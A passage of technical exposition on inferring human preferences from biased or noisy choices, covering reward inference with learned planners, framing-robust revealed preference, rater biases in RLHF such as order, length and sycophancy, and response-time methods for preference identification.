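2. Hold the planner fixed and find the rewards that best explain her behavior on 1,000 other maps.

The known rewards rule out the sign flip, because a planner that seeks the worst squares would predict the wrong moves on the first 7,000 maps. They also rule out a planner that ignores the rewards, if the person's behavior changes when the rewards do. But a planner could fit all 7,000 maps and behave differently on the others. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the person plans the same way on similar maps, and penalize complicated networks.

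Their second algorithm has no known rewards and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on 7,000 random maps and fit the planner to its behavior.
2. Hold this planner fixed and infer rewards from the real person's behavior on 8,000 maps.
3. Starting from these estimates, adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit her behavior better.

They tested both algorithms on 12 simulated people. Some were optimal, and others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. Half of them also chose with logit noise. Each score is the true reward a machine would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

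| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal person | Noisy person who doesn't foresee temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behavior | 67 | 87 | 53 |
| Assume logit choice | 80 | 74 | 77 |
| First algorithm (some known rewards) | 90 | 87 | 99 |
| Second algorithm (near-optimal start) | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Second algorithm without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On average, both algorithms did better than assuming a fixed planner. Known rewards helped most with the noisy, tempted person, because her behavior was far from optimal and a near-optimal starting point fit it poorly.

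Without the near-optimal start, the second algorithm failed just as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. It predicted behavior best but inferred the least useful rewards. For the optimal person, it predicted 72 percent of moves on grids with new walls, compared with 64 percent for the version with the near-optimal start, yet a machine using its inferred rewards would have collected almost nothing. A developer who chose between the two versions by how well they predict behavior would therefore have picked the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

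Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the results, because the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. With an exact planner for the optimal person, the program scored 98 percent, a bigger improvement than learning the bias had brought for her. This comparison is a little unfair to the learning algorithms, because the exact planner was right for that person. Averaged over all 12 people, it scored only 72 percent, mainly because it failed with some of the noisy ones.

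The 2019 experiments used small grids and no real people. Anca Dragan, one of Shah's co-authors, later worked with Chan on biases that the program is given in advance, and with Hong on the harm done by biases it isn't given. Hong and colleagues cite the 2019 work as evidence that learning a general bias without prior knowledge is difficult. Shah and colleagues had suggested combining what researchers already know about human biases with learning from data.

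### Choosing the distortion that makes choices most consistent

Economists can also estimate a bias when the goal is unknown, by assuming that people would choose consistently if they didn't have the bias. In *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, Seror (2024) starts with a record of choices that may fail Afriat's test. He specifies a family of distortions, such as inattention, and finds the one whose correction brings the record closest to passing. He measures closeness with indices such as Afriat's measure of wasted money. He estimates a utility function only after finding the distortion.

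Like Shah and colleagues' second algorithm, this method relies on people being nearly rational. Their algorithm starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it to fit the behavior, while Seror adjusts the data until they look like the choices of a maximizer. In both cases, the answer depends on which planners the method can reach.

Shopper B, who bought the dearer food in bulk on both trips, shows why. Seror extends his method to cover misperceived prices, so suppose that B misread some of the price tags. Several distortions make his record perfectly consistent:

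| What B may have misread | What his purchases then reveal |
|---|---|
| Both tags on both trips, each time swapping them | Nothing about which of his two bundles he prefers |
| Both tags on the second trip only, swapping them | He prefers (1, 4) |
| Both tags on the first trip only, swapping them | He prefers (4, 1) |
| All tags, taking both foods to cost 1.50 on both trips | He likes both bundles equally |

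All four corrections remove the contradiction completely, so the observer can't use consistency to choose between them. If the observer allows only inattention, in which B sees a mixture of the true price and a usual price of 1.50, that restriction determines the answer. The observer picks the last correction, because the contradiction shrinks as B pays less attention to the true prices and disappears when he ignores them.

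If distortions are unrestricted, a degenerate one can fit the data as well as any other. For example, B may have believed on each trip that he could afford only the bundle he bought. This kind of distortion makes every possible record consistent, so no one's purchases would reveal anything. Seror therefore requires that the corrected data could still violate rationality. He checks this by calculating how often a random chooser would fail Afriat's test with the corrected data, and finds about the same rate as with the original data. A stricter check would fit a new distortion to each random record, since a flexible family of distortions might make random choices look consistent too.

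Seror applied the method to an investment experiment and to supermarket purchases. Besides inattention, he considered *salience*, in which people give too much weight to whatever stands out. For every person in both data sets, one of these two families explained more than 99 percent of the violations, and salience usually did better. In the original investment data, women and older people looked more averse to risk. After the correction for bias, these differences became much weaker, because the method attributed more of these people's cautious choices to bias.

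This could matter for a financial adviser, who might otherwise recommend investments that are too safe. But it depends on salience being the real cause of the inconsistencies, and the improved consistency doesn't show that it is. The method also can't detect a bias that leaves choices consistent. Shopper A's choices are already consistent, so the method would correct nothing, even if she always divides her money by habit. An observer could detect such a habit by paying her according to a known formula for the value of each bundle and seeing whether she still divided her money the same way.

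### What raters believe about the agent

When people rate an AI system's behavior, their beliefs about the system are part of their planner. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Whether the short road is better depends on how well the car drives. They propose a model in which raters use logit choice but value each action by how they expect the car to behave afterwards. In one common model, raters instead expect the car to behave optimally.

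Suppose saving time is worth 2 to a rater and a crash is worth −100. If she thinks the car has a 1 percent chance of crashing on the cliff road, that road is worth 2 − 1 = 1 more to her than the safe one, and she prefers it 73 percent of the time. If she thinks the chance is 3 percent, the cliff road is worth 1 less than the safe one, and she prefers it 27 percent of the time. A developer who assumes she expects perfect driving would wrongly conclude from the 27 percent that she dislikes saving time.

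Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real ratings. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, they had 46 people in each group.

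People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The result is good evidence that a short video can change ratings, but weaker evidence that beliefs about the car caused the change, since watching a crash may make people more cautious in general. When Dandekar and colleagues asked the two groups which skills the car should learn, those who had seen the crash expressed more concern about its safety. This shows that the video affected their view of the car, but it doesn't establish that this view changed their ratings.

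They also ran simulations in which an agent could take random steps near a cliff, and the raters had right or wrong beliefs about how often it did. When the agent took no random steps, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for raters who thought half of its steps were random. When half of its steps were random, raters who knew this produced −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who thought none were. But when 10 percent of its steps were random, raters who knew the true rate did worse (1.5) than raters who thought none were random (3.1).

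A developer could measure raters' beliefs by giving them a task with a known goal, such as paying them to pick the clip after which the car is more likely to arrive safely. Their picks would show how well they expect the car to drive. Dandekar and colleagues suggest changing the beliefs instead, by showing raters typical examples of what the system currently does. They warn that a developer could choose examples that manipulate raters into giving the answers it wants.

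### Whether a bias carries over

All these corrections assume that people make the same errors, or at least the same kind of errors, whether or not the goal is known. Shah and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. They find it reasonable for variations of one task but expect people to use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Their experiments can't test it because each simulated person has the same bias on every map.

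Some evidence supports the assumption that biases carry over between tasks. The Lunar Lander players misjudged gravity on more than one layout, and Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people underestimated inertia when predicting the path of a moving object. Seror found that salience explained most people's inconsistencies better than inattention did, both in investing and in grocery shopping. But the two tasks involved different people. His results therefore suggest that a type of bias may be common to both tasks, but they don't show that one person's bias is equally strong in both.

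Other evidence is less encouraging. The effect of anchoring seems to differ between chocolate and wine. Pharmacists' unusual preference for store-brand headache pills doesn't extend to salt, so a measure of their response to brands of one product would poorly predict their response to brands of the other. The driving study suggests that a bias can change even within one task, since a single video shifted people's ratings. A developer who measured raters' beliefs might have to measure them again after the raters saw the system fail.

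An observer can test the assumption by comparing the bias across tasks with known goals. If the till attracts Maria equally strongly to vouchers, raffle tickets and coins, he has more reason to expect the same with food. He can't check this with food itself, because he doesn't know which food she prefers. Developers can similarly measure how much raters favor long answers on arithmetic questions, where they know which answers are correct. But they need the raters most for questions such as how to comfort a friend, where extra length may improve the answer.

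However, the observer may not need the bias to be exactly the same for food as for vouchers. Suppose Maria takes the cake by the till on 90 percent of days, which gives log odds of about 2.2. The till accounted for log odds of 1 with vouchers, so she must like cake better than fruit unless the till's effect is more than twice as large with food. If she takes the cake on 75 percent of days, the log odds are only about 1.1, and a slightly larger effect than with vouchers would reverse the conclusion.

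## Choices that change with how the options are presented

The spot by the till is a *frame*, a feature of the presentation that should not affect which option is better for the chooser. The voucher test measured how strongly this frame attracts Maria. If the canteen has many customers, an observer can learn about their preferences without measuring the attraction, by moving the food and comparing what people take.

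Suppose 60 percent of customers take cake when the fruit is by the till, and 90 percent take cake when the cake is there. An observer who takes every choice at face value will get two different estimates of how many people prefer cake. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; journal version 2020), Goldin and Reck trust only the choices of people whom the frame doesn't affect. These people serve as a benchmark, much as pharmacists did for headache pills, but the observer doesn't have to know in advance who they are.

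### Customers who ignore the till

Each customer comes once, so the observer never sees the same person under both layouts. He can still work out how many people ignore the till if he makes four assumptions:

- The layout doesn't change which food is better for a customer. (Summer and winter would not count as frames for a choice between ice cream and hot chocolate.)
- Which layout a customer faces has nothing to do with what she would choose, as when the canteen picks the layout at random.
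- A customer who would choose the same food under both layouts prefers that food.
- The till pushes nobody the opposite way, so nobody takes cake only when it is far from the till.

A customer who reaches past the fruit for the cake would then also take cake if it were by the till. So 60 percent of customers always take cake. By the same reasoning, the 10 percent who take fruit when the cake is by the till always take fruit, and the remaining 30 percent follow the till. If L is the share who take cake when the frame favors fruit, and H is the share who take it when the frame favors cake, then

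share of customers who choose consistently = L + (1 − H)

share of consistent customers who prefer cake = L / (L + 1 − H)

Here 70 percent of customers choose consistently, and about 86 percent of those (60/70) prefer cake. The share of all customers who prefer cake is between 60 percent, if every follower prefers fruit, and 90 percent, if every follower prefers cake.

The fourth assumption fails if some contrarians avoid whatever is by the till because they suspect the canteen is trying to get rid of it. They can make up at most 10 percent of customers, because they all take fruit when the cake is by the till and only 10 percent of customers do that. At least 50 percent of customers would still always take cake, and the share of consistent customers who choose cake would be at least 86 percent.

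Contrarians can make inferences about preferences more misleading when the frame appears to have little effect. Suppose 60 percent of people take cake when it is by the till, and 55 percent take cake when fruit is there instead. It could be that 15 percent always take cake, 45 percent take whichever is by the till and 40 percent take the other option. As many as 85 percent could then prefer fruit, although most people take cake under both layouts.

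Random errors can also break the bounds. Suppose every customer prefers cake but follows logit choice, with log odds for cake of 0.4 when the fruit is by the till and 2.2 when the cake is. These odds produce the original 60 and 90 percent, but the share who prefer cake is 100 percent, outside the range. Some customers would take fruit under both layouts by mistake, contrary to the third assumption. If the randomness instead reflects their moods, customers who would take fruit under both layouts want fruit that day, and the bounds hold.

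### What the followers want

To learn more about what the 30 percent prefer, the observer has to know how a customer's preference is related to her tendency to follow the till, because the followers may well differ from the other customers. If people reach past the nearest food only when they care enough, and cake lovers care more than fruit lovers, most cake lovers will be among the consistent customers, and fewer than 86 percent of the followers will prefer cake.

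One approach is to group customers by age, income and other characteristics, and assume that within each group the followers have the same preferences as the consistent customers. The observer can then apply the formulas to each group separately, although he never learns which individuals are followers.

Another is to change how easily the frame sways people. Suppose the canteen puts up a sign asking customers to look at both counters, and the shares who take cake change from 60 and 90 percent to 70 and 85 percent. Then 70 percent always take cake, 15 percent always take fruit and 15 percent follow the till. The sign has made another 15 percent of customers consistent, and two thirds of them prefer cake. The range for the share of all customers who prefer cake narrows to between 70 and 85 percent. Goldin and Reck call such a sign a *decision quality instrument*. It must not make anyone more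 susceptible to the frame or change what people want, so a sign praising fruit would not qualify.

The observer can also adopt a full model of why people follow the frame, or conclude that those who follow it have no preference to find, as Infante and colleagues suspect of some choosers. Goldin and Reck point out that in the second case the analysis need not go beyond the 86 percent.

### Saving for retirement

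Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees joined its pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. The firm added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6 percent of pay. When employees had to sign up, 49.1 percent joined, compared with 85.9 percent when enrollment was automatic.

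So 49.1 + 14.1 = 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of these preferred to enroll. What follows for everyone else depends on the assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Followers who prefer to enroll | All employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first three assumptions | Anything | At least 35% |
| Also that the default pushes nobody the opposite way | Anything | 49–86% |
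| Also that followers are no keener to enroll than consistent employees | At most 78% | 49–78% |
| Instead, that followers want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Instead, that people resist the default only if enough is at stake for them | 56% | 69% |

The data give some support to the third row. In groups with more consistent employees, a larger share of the consistent employees preferred to enroll. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrollment. The last two rows are based on quite different assumptions about why people follow defaults, but both estimates of the share of all employees who prefer to enroll are well above half.

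The method's weak point is its assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers stayed out of the plan. Present bias may have kept them out under both defaults, in which case the method counts their mistake as a preference. Goldin and Reck suggest that staying out may not have been a mistake, because the employer's contributions belonged to an employee only after two years, and groups whose members tended to leave sooner were also less keen to enroll. This explanation fits the data closely, but it doesn't rule out present bias, because groups that leave early may also be more impatient.

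### Which answer comes first

When a rater compares two answers from an AI system, their order is a clear example of a frame, because it doesn't change how good either answer is. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured the effect of order with 46 people who listened to answers and rated them. Order changed the ratings by about 2.6 points in favor of the more recent answer. By comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived sound quality was associated with a rise of about 7.8 points.

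A developer can randomize the order of the two answers so that neither benefits overall from its position, but this doesn't recover the raters' preferences. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose answer A when it is in the worse position and 90 percent when it is in the better one. With random order, A wins 75 percent of comparisons. But 75 percent of raters actually prefer A only if exactly half of the followers, the 30 percent who choose whichever answer is in the better position, prefer A. Goldin and Reck make the same point about referendums, where randomizing the wording of a question pulls the result toward one half.

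The size of this effect varies from pair to pair. Suppose that for another pair, C and D, 24 percent of raters always choose C, 4 percent always choose D and 72 percent choose according to the order. As with A and B, about 86 percent of consistent raters prefer the more popular answer, but C wins only 60 percent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these results would treat C as only slightly better than D, even though the margin may be small because raters found the pair tedious to read. Under the four assumptions, randomizing the order never reverses the majority preference among consistent raters.

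Researchers who use language models as judges can avoid part of the problem by presenting each pair in both orders. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided between 8 and 84 percent of the choices, depending on the run, with a median of 40 percent. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) fits its main ranking only to pairs where the same answer wins in both orders, and lists the other pairs separately because averaging would hide them. This is the consistent-chooser strategy, but it doesn't require assuming that nobody is contrarian. Presenting both orders is harder with people, who may remember and repeat their first answer.

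Developers can also drop inconsistent raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tried this with raters' judgments of harm, and the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also found that the inconsistencies are biased in particular directions, so they don't simply cancel out. Dropping these raters may remove mistakes, but the remaining labels reflect only what consistent people want. At the insurance firm, dropping inconsistent people would have given more weight to the well paid.

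Some raters may have hardly any preference between two answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then had to justify their choice. In four trials each, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Thirty-nine people missed all four swaps. They may not have cared which answer was better, or they may have chosen for good reasons and then forgotten the text. Either way, asking raters to explain their choices is a poor check on whether the labels are right.

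### Length and agreement

Length also affects ratings. Among the listeners in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, the effect of length was about 3.5 points, somewhat larger than the effect of order. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but not necessarily more accurate or safer.

But length is a harder case than order because it can matter to the reader. A longer answer about a medicine may include a warning that the shorter one omits, or it may add filler that makes the warning harder to find. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose an answer in its short version and 90 percent choose it in its long version. The 30 percent who switch may have been swayed by padding, or they may have wanted the explanation. If they wanted the explanation, length is not a frame, and an observer who treated their choices as inconsistent would discard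 good evidence of what they want.

An experiment can't easily vary length alone. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated answers of different quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons. Raters picked the better answer 66.9 percent of the time, but these choices don't show whether they preferred it for its quality or its length. To reverse the difference in length, the paper generated new answers at set word counts, and 12 raters judged 300 of these new pairs. The paper acknowledges that this still doesn't separate a bias toward length from a response to quality. A model has to leave out or add content to meet a word count, so the content changes along with the length.

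Agreement with the user raises the same difficulty. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic AI's answers 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's. They also trusted the sycophantic AI 6 to 9 percent more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an AI in discussions with users. The "objective" version scored 3.66 for respect, while the most sycophantic one scored 4.47. Users were also less satisfied with the "objective" version.

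The objective version also made users' odds of losing confidence in their opinions about five times as high as the ordinary version did. That may be why they liked it less, but if their opinions were wrong, it may also have been its most useful effect. A developer who wants to give users what they enjoy might count agreement as part of a good answer, while one who wants them to judge matters well would treat it as a frame. Deciding which developer is right requires a normative assumption in addition to the ratings.

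Agreement also doesn't affect every rater the same way. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people evaluate replies about personal and work conflicts. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. If flattery attracts some raters and repels others, a developer who compares a flattering version with a plain one has contrarians in the data, and the formulas above will misclassify them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that perceptions also depend on the form of flattery. People associated an AI's excitement, but not its obsequiousness, with good qualities. It also found a link between sycophancy and seeming empathic, so a developer who penalized everything that goes with sycophancy could remove some of the warmth that users have good reason to value.

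### What randomization can and cannot fix

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison like a medical trial, where the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. A developer can learn from the data what raters would choose if they saw other answers, as long as nothing hidden affects both what a rater sees and what she chooses, and every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. Since no dataset contains every possible text, they replace the second condition with the requirement that every combination of the features that matter to raters, such as truthfulness and tone, has some chance of appearing.

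The first condition often fails when users write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about specialized topics, get answers full of jargon and may like the jargon. A reward model could then predict that everyone likes jargon in answers on these topics. Randomly assigning prompts to raters removes the correlation between topic and expertise, because laypeople then also judge the specialized answers.

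Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem with data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When each group saw only the prompts typical of its own aim, all three reward models were less than 55 percent accurate on the other group's prompts, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models improved as the groups' prompts overlapped more. One design that discouraged the model from relying on the type of prompt also helped, but it could not make up for the missing overlap.

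Random assignment doesn't break links between features of the answers themselves. Complete answers are rarely short, whoever reads them. To see how much such links matter, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated raters who cared about truthfulness and, three times as much, about following instructions. They trained reward models on datasets in which the two features were more or less closely correlated:

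| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar data would hardly notice the problem. In the full dataset from which the examples were drawn, the correlation is 0.63. One suggested remedy is to generate pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. This is a good idea for tone or formatting, but for length it has the same difficulty that *JudgmentBench* had.

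Randomization also does not remove differences between people. If half of the raters want detailed answers and half want short ones, the average preference describes neither group, no matter how the developer assigns the prompts.

Even a perfect experiment would only measure how a feature changes raters' choices. If random assignment showed that an extra paragraph raises an answer's share of wins from 60 to 90 percent, the developer would know that the paragraph caused the change, but not whether the raters who switched were right. The order of the answers and their truthfulness both affect choices, and we call order a bias and truthfulness a reason because of what we already believe about good answers. A developer could get more evidence about length by testing whether readers of the longer answer understand the subject better or make fewer errors when they act on it.

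### Training raters to fit a model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) change raters' behavior to fit the planner that the algorithm assumes, whereas the observer has so far tried to correct for the way raters respond. Their raters compare short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

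The question "Which path do you prefer?" has more than one reasonable interpretation in this game. Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal. In one clip it drives three moves away and picks up a coin, and in the other it drives three moves toward the goal.

| | Away, with a coin | Toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best score still possible afterwards | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
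| Total | 35 | 40 |
| Regret (shortfall from the best total, 40) | 5 | 0 |

A rater who counts the points within the clip will prefer the first path, and one who looks for the smaller regret will prefer the second. Most RLHF algorithms assume that raters count points. If the raters judge by regret, such an algorithm may infer a negative reward for coins.

The researchers taught the raters the point values, so the researchers knew what the raters were supposed to want. They then tried displaying each clip's points or regret, training raters to calculate one or the other, and rewording the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage raters to count points, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

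| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward counting points | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then rating a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The untrained group also already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. In another version of the game, chance affected where the vehicle went. In that version, a question meant to make people consider each clip's expected outcome had no significant effect of that kind, but it unintentionally shifted them toward regret.

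In most comparisons, rewards learned from the influenced raters led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a significance test, and most of the groups were very small. A close fit between raters and model also does not guarantee good rewards. In one case, people trained to count points did so, but the rewards learned from their answers got worse, which the researchers attribute to the limits of what such answers can reveal about the reward.

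In the driving game, this approach mostly gets raters to answer the same question, rather than removing a mistake or installing the researcher's model. A rater who counts points and one who judges by regret can want exactly the same thing from the vehicle but answer different questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their reward function, not the function itself. The two questions can also complement each other. In the paper's example, counting points shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and judging by regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

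The distinction is harder to maintain when raters bring their own values. Suppose a developer trains raters to prefer replies that challenge a distressed user, and their labels then fit his reward model better. The raters may have learned to recognize unhelpful comfort, or they may just be repeating his opinion of what helps. He could even train them to always pick the longer answer. Their choices would then be perfectly predictable but, like the output of Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, would give no information about what the raters want.

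A developer could test whether training overrides raters' goals by giving groups of raters different known goals before the same training. If the rewards learned from their answers still differ in line with those goals, the training hasn't overridden them. The driving experiments don't test this, because everyone within each game learned the same point values.

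## Response times and the noise in comparison labels

A rater who understands the question and ignores the order of the answers may still pick answer a today and answer b tomorrow. Lambert lists noisy data among the reasons why training on preferences is more complex than teaching a model to follow instructions. Developers usually allow for the noise with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

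probability that the rater picks a over b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Developers choose the scores that make the raters' picks as likely as possible under the formula. If a wins 73 percent of comparisons, its score ends up 1 point higher than b's, and if it wins 88 percent, its score ends up 2 points higher.

### What the Bradley–Terry model fixes

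The formula is logit choice between two options with σ set to 1. The rater feels a difference of r(a) − r(b) plus noise, and she picks a if the total is positive. The model fixes both the scale and the shape of this noise.

Suppose *a* is 1 point better than *b* for two raters. The careful rater (σ = 0.5) picks *a* 88 percent of the time, and the tired one (σ = 2) picks it 62 percent of the time. A developer who sets σ to 1 for both will infer a difference of 2 points from the first rater and half a point from the second. Both estimates are the wrong size, but the developer still correctly infers that *a* is better. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) fixes the scale in the same way and notes that a different scale would change the predicted probabilities but not which option is predicted as most likely.

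Assuming the wrong shape for the noise can reverse the inferred preference. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise is symmetric around zero, which implies that the answer chosen more often is better. Suppose a rater feels a difference of +1 in favor of a 55 percent of the time and −2 the other 45 percent. Perhaps a is slightly better written but omits a step, which bothers her a lot whenever she imagines following the instructions. She picks a more often, but the average difference is 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.35, so b is better on average. The Bradley–Terry model would put a ahead by 0.2.

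*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer 2018; journal version 2021) shows how such noise can arise naturally. In its example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20, and her attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. She takes the gamble only 40 percent of the time, but its average utility is slightly higher than that of the sure payment, because when she prefers the gamble, she prefers it strongly. The paper also proves that choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options if the noise can have any shape. Haile and colleagues had already pointed this out for behavior in a single game.

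### Faster decisions when the difference is larger

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace the assumption about the shape of the noise with one about response times. Psychologists have long known that people decide faster when the options differ more, so people spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them. The effect appears when people say which of two numbers is larger, and a 1937 study found it for favorite colors. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, describe it as a basic property of the leading models of decision-making.

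Suppose one person chooses between a and b many times. Let p(a) be the share of occasions on which she picks a, and F_a(t) the share of those picks that she makes within time t. The theorem says that she prefers a, at least weakly, if

p(a) × F_a(t) ≥ p(b) × F_b(t) for every time t

In other words, among the choices she makes within any given response time, she must pick a at least as often as b. If she picks a more often than b within some response time, she strictly prefers a.

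Suppose Ines and Karl each compare the same two answers 100 times:

| Picks made within | Ines: a | Ines: b | Karl: a | Karl: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 seconds | 40 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Any time | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

If a is also ahead at every time in between, Ines prefers a, even though she picked b more often between 2 and 4 seconds. Karl picked a just as often as she did, but his fast picks were mostly for b, so he may like b a lot when he likes it, and the theorem leaves his preference open. The theorem can never show that someone prefers the option they picked less often, because the option they picked more often is always ahead at the end.

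The proof relies on faster picks coming from larger felt differences. A person picks a within 2 seconds when the difference in favor of a exceeds some threshold, and picks b within 2 seconds when the difference in favor of b exceeds the same threshold. As the time limit t increases, the threshold falls to zero. If a is picked at least as often as b within every time limit, then for every size of difference, a is favored by at least that much at least as often as b is. The average difference therefore can't favor b. The observer doesn't need to know how large a difference leads to a 2-second decision, only that larger differences lead to faster ones.

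If the noise is symmetric, the better option always passes this test. A developer who believes in the Bradley–Terry model therefore loses nothing by using the test, given enough data, and can also use it to check the model. If neither answer stays ahead, as with Karl, either the noise isn't symmetric or the response times don't reflect the felt differences.

The theorem still restricts the planner by assuming that the noise averages out to zero, which excludes a constant bias. If a rater always feels an extra half point for the longer answer, the inferred preference will include that half point. The theorem also can't rule out the sign flip, because a perverse rater who picks the worse answer, and does so faster the worse it is, would leave the same record as one who picks the better answer.

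### How many choices the theorem settles

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) applied the theorem to two earlier experiments, one by Davis-Stober and colleagues and one by Kalenscher and colleagues. For *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues ran a new experiment. In all three experiments, people chose repeatedly between lotteries for real money.

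| Experiment | People | Choices per person | Share of choices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues | 60 | 20 pairs, 12 times in each of four conditions | 57% |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 30 | 10 pairs, 20 times | 77% |
| Common ratio experiment | 115 | 18 pairs, 11 times | Almost 90% |

The common ratio experiment concerns a well-known pattern in which many people prefer a sure payment of 16 to an 80 percent chance of 21, but prefer a 20 percent chance of 21 to a 25 percent chance of 16. The second pair is the first with all probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory nobody should switch. Some economists have suggested that people only seem to switch because their choices are noisy. The experiment found the switch in preferences that the theorem had identified, so noise alone can't explain it.

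These shares are encouraging, but the theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact frequencies and times, and 11 to 20 repetitions give only rough estimates. Someone who was indifferent between two lotteries would pick one or the other at least 8 times out of 12 in 39 percent of cases. Some of the settled choices may therefore be due to chance.

### Predicting comparisons nobody has made

If the observer assumes symmetric noise, response times can also reveal preferences between options a person has never compared. Suppose she usually picks a over c quickly and b over c slowly. Then a is probably much better than c, and b only a little better, so she should prefer a to b.

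Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, explain how to measure the speed with which a person picks a over c. The observer finds the response time within which the person picks a in half of all her choices between the two, counting those where she picks c in the total. If the noise is symmetric, the difference in value she feels exceeds its average in half of these choices, so this is how long she takes when the difference is exactly average. A shorter time means a larger average difference. The mean or median time of her picks of a would not work, because it also depends on how often she picks c.

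They report that the journal version of *Time Will Tell* used this method to predict choices between snacks with 81 percent accuracy. For the two older lottery experiments, they correctly predicted 76 and 72 percent of new choices, while standard economic models reached at most 60 and 59 percent. Those models describe a person's preferences with a formula that has few parameters, and the new method doesn't, so part of the improvement may come from this flexibility rather than from the response times. The advantage disappeared when they predicted choice frequencies instead and added the assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

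### What a learning program could gain

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times in machine learning. A preference-based bandit is a program that learns which options are best by asking people to compare them. It has to learn from few questions, so extra information from each answer is useful.

The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology shows how much time can add. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, at +B for answer a or −B for answer b. The evidence drifts toward the better answer at a speed v, which measures the strength of her preference. If her decisions take T seconds on average, the evidence ends up at v × T on average. It also ends at +B on a share p of occasions and at −B on the rest, which averages B × (2p − 1). Setting the two equal gives

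v / B = (2p − 1) / T

Suppose a rater compares a with b 20 times and picks a every time, then compares c with d 20 times and picks c every time. Her choices don't show which preference is stronger. If she takes 1 second on average for the first pair and 4 seconds for the second, the formula gives strengths of 1 and 0.25, so her preference for a over b is four times as strong.

### When something else drives the time

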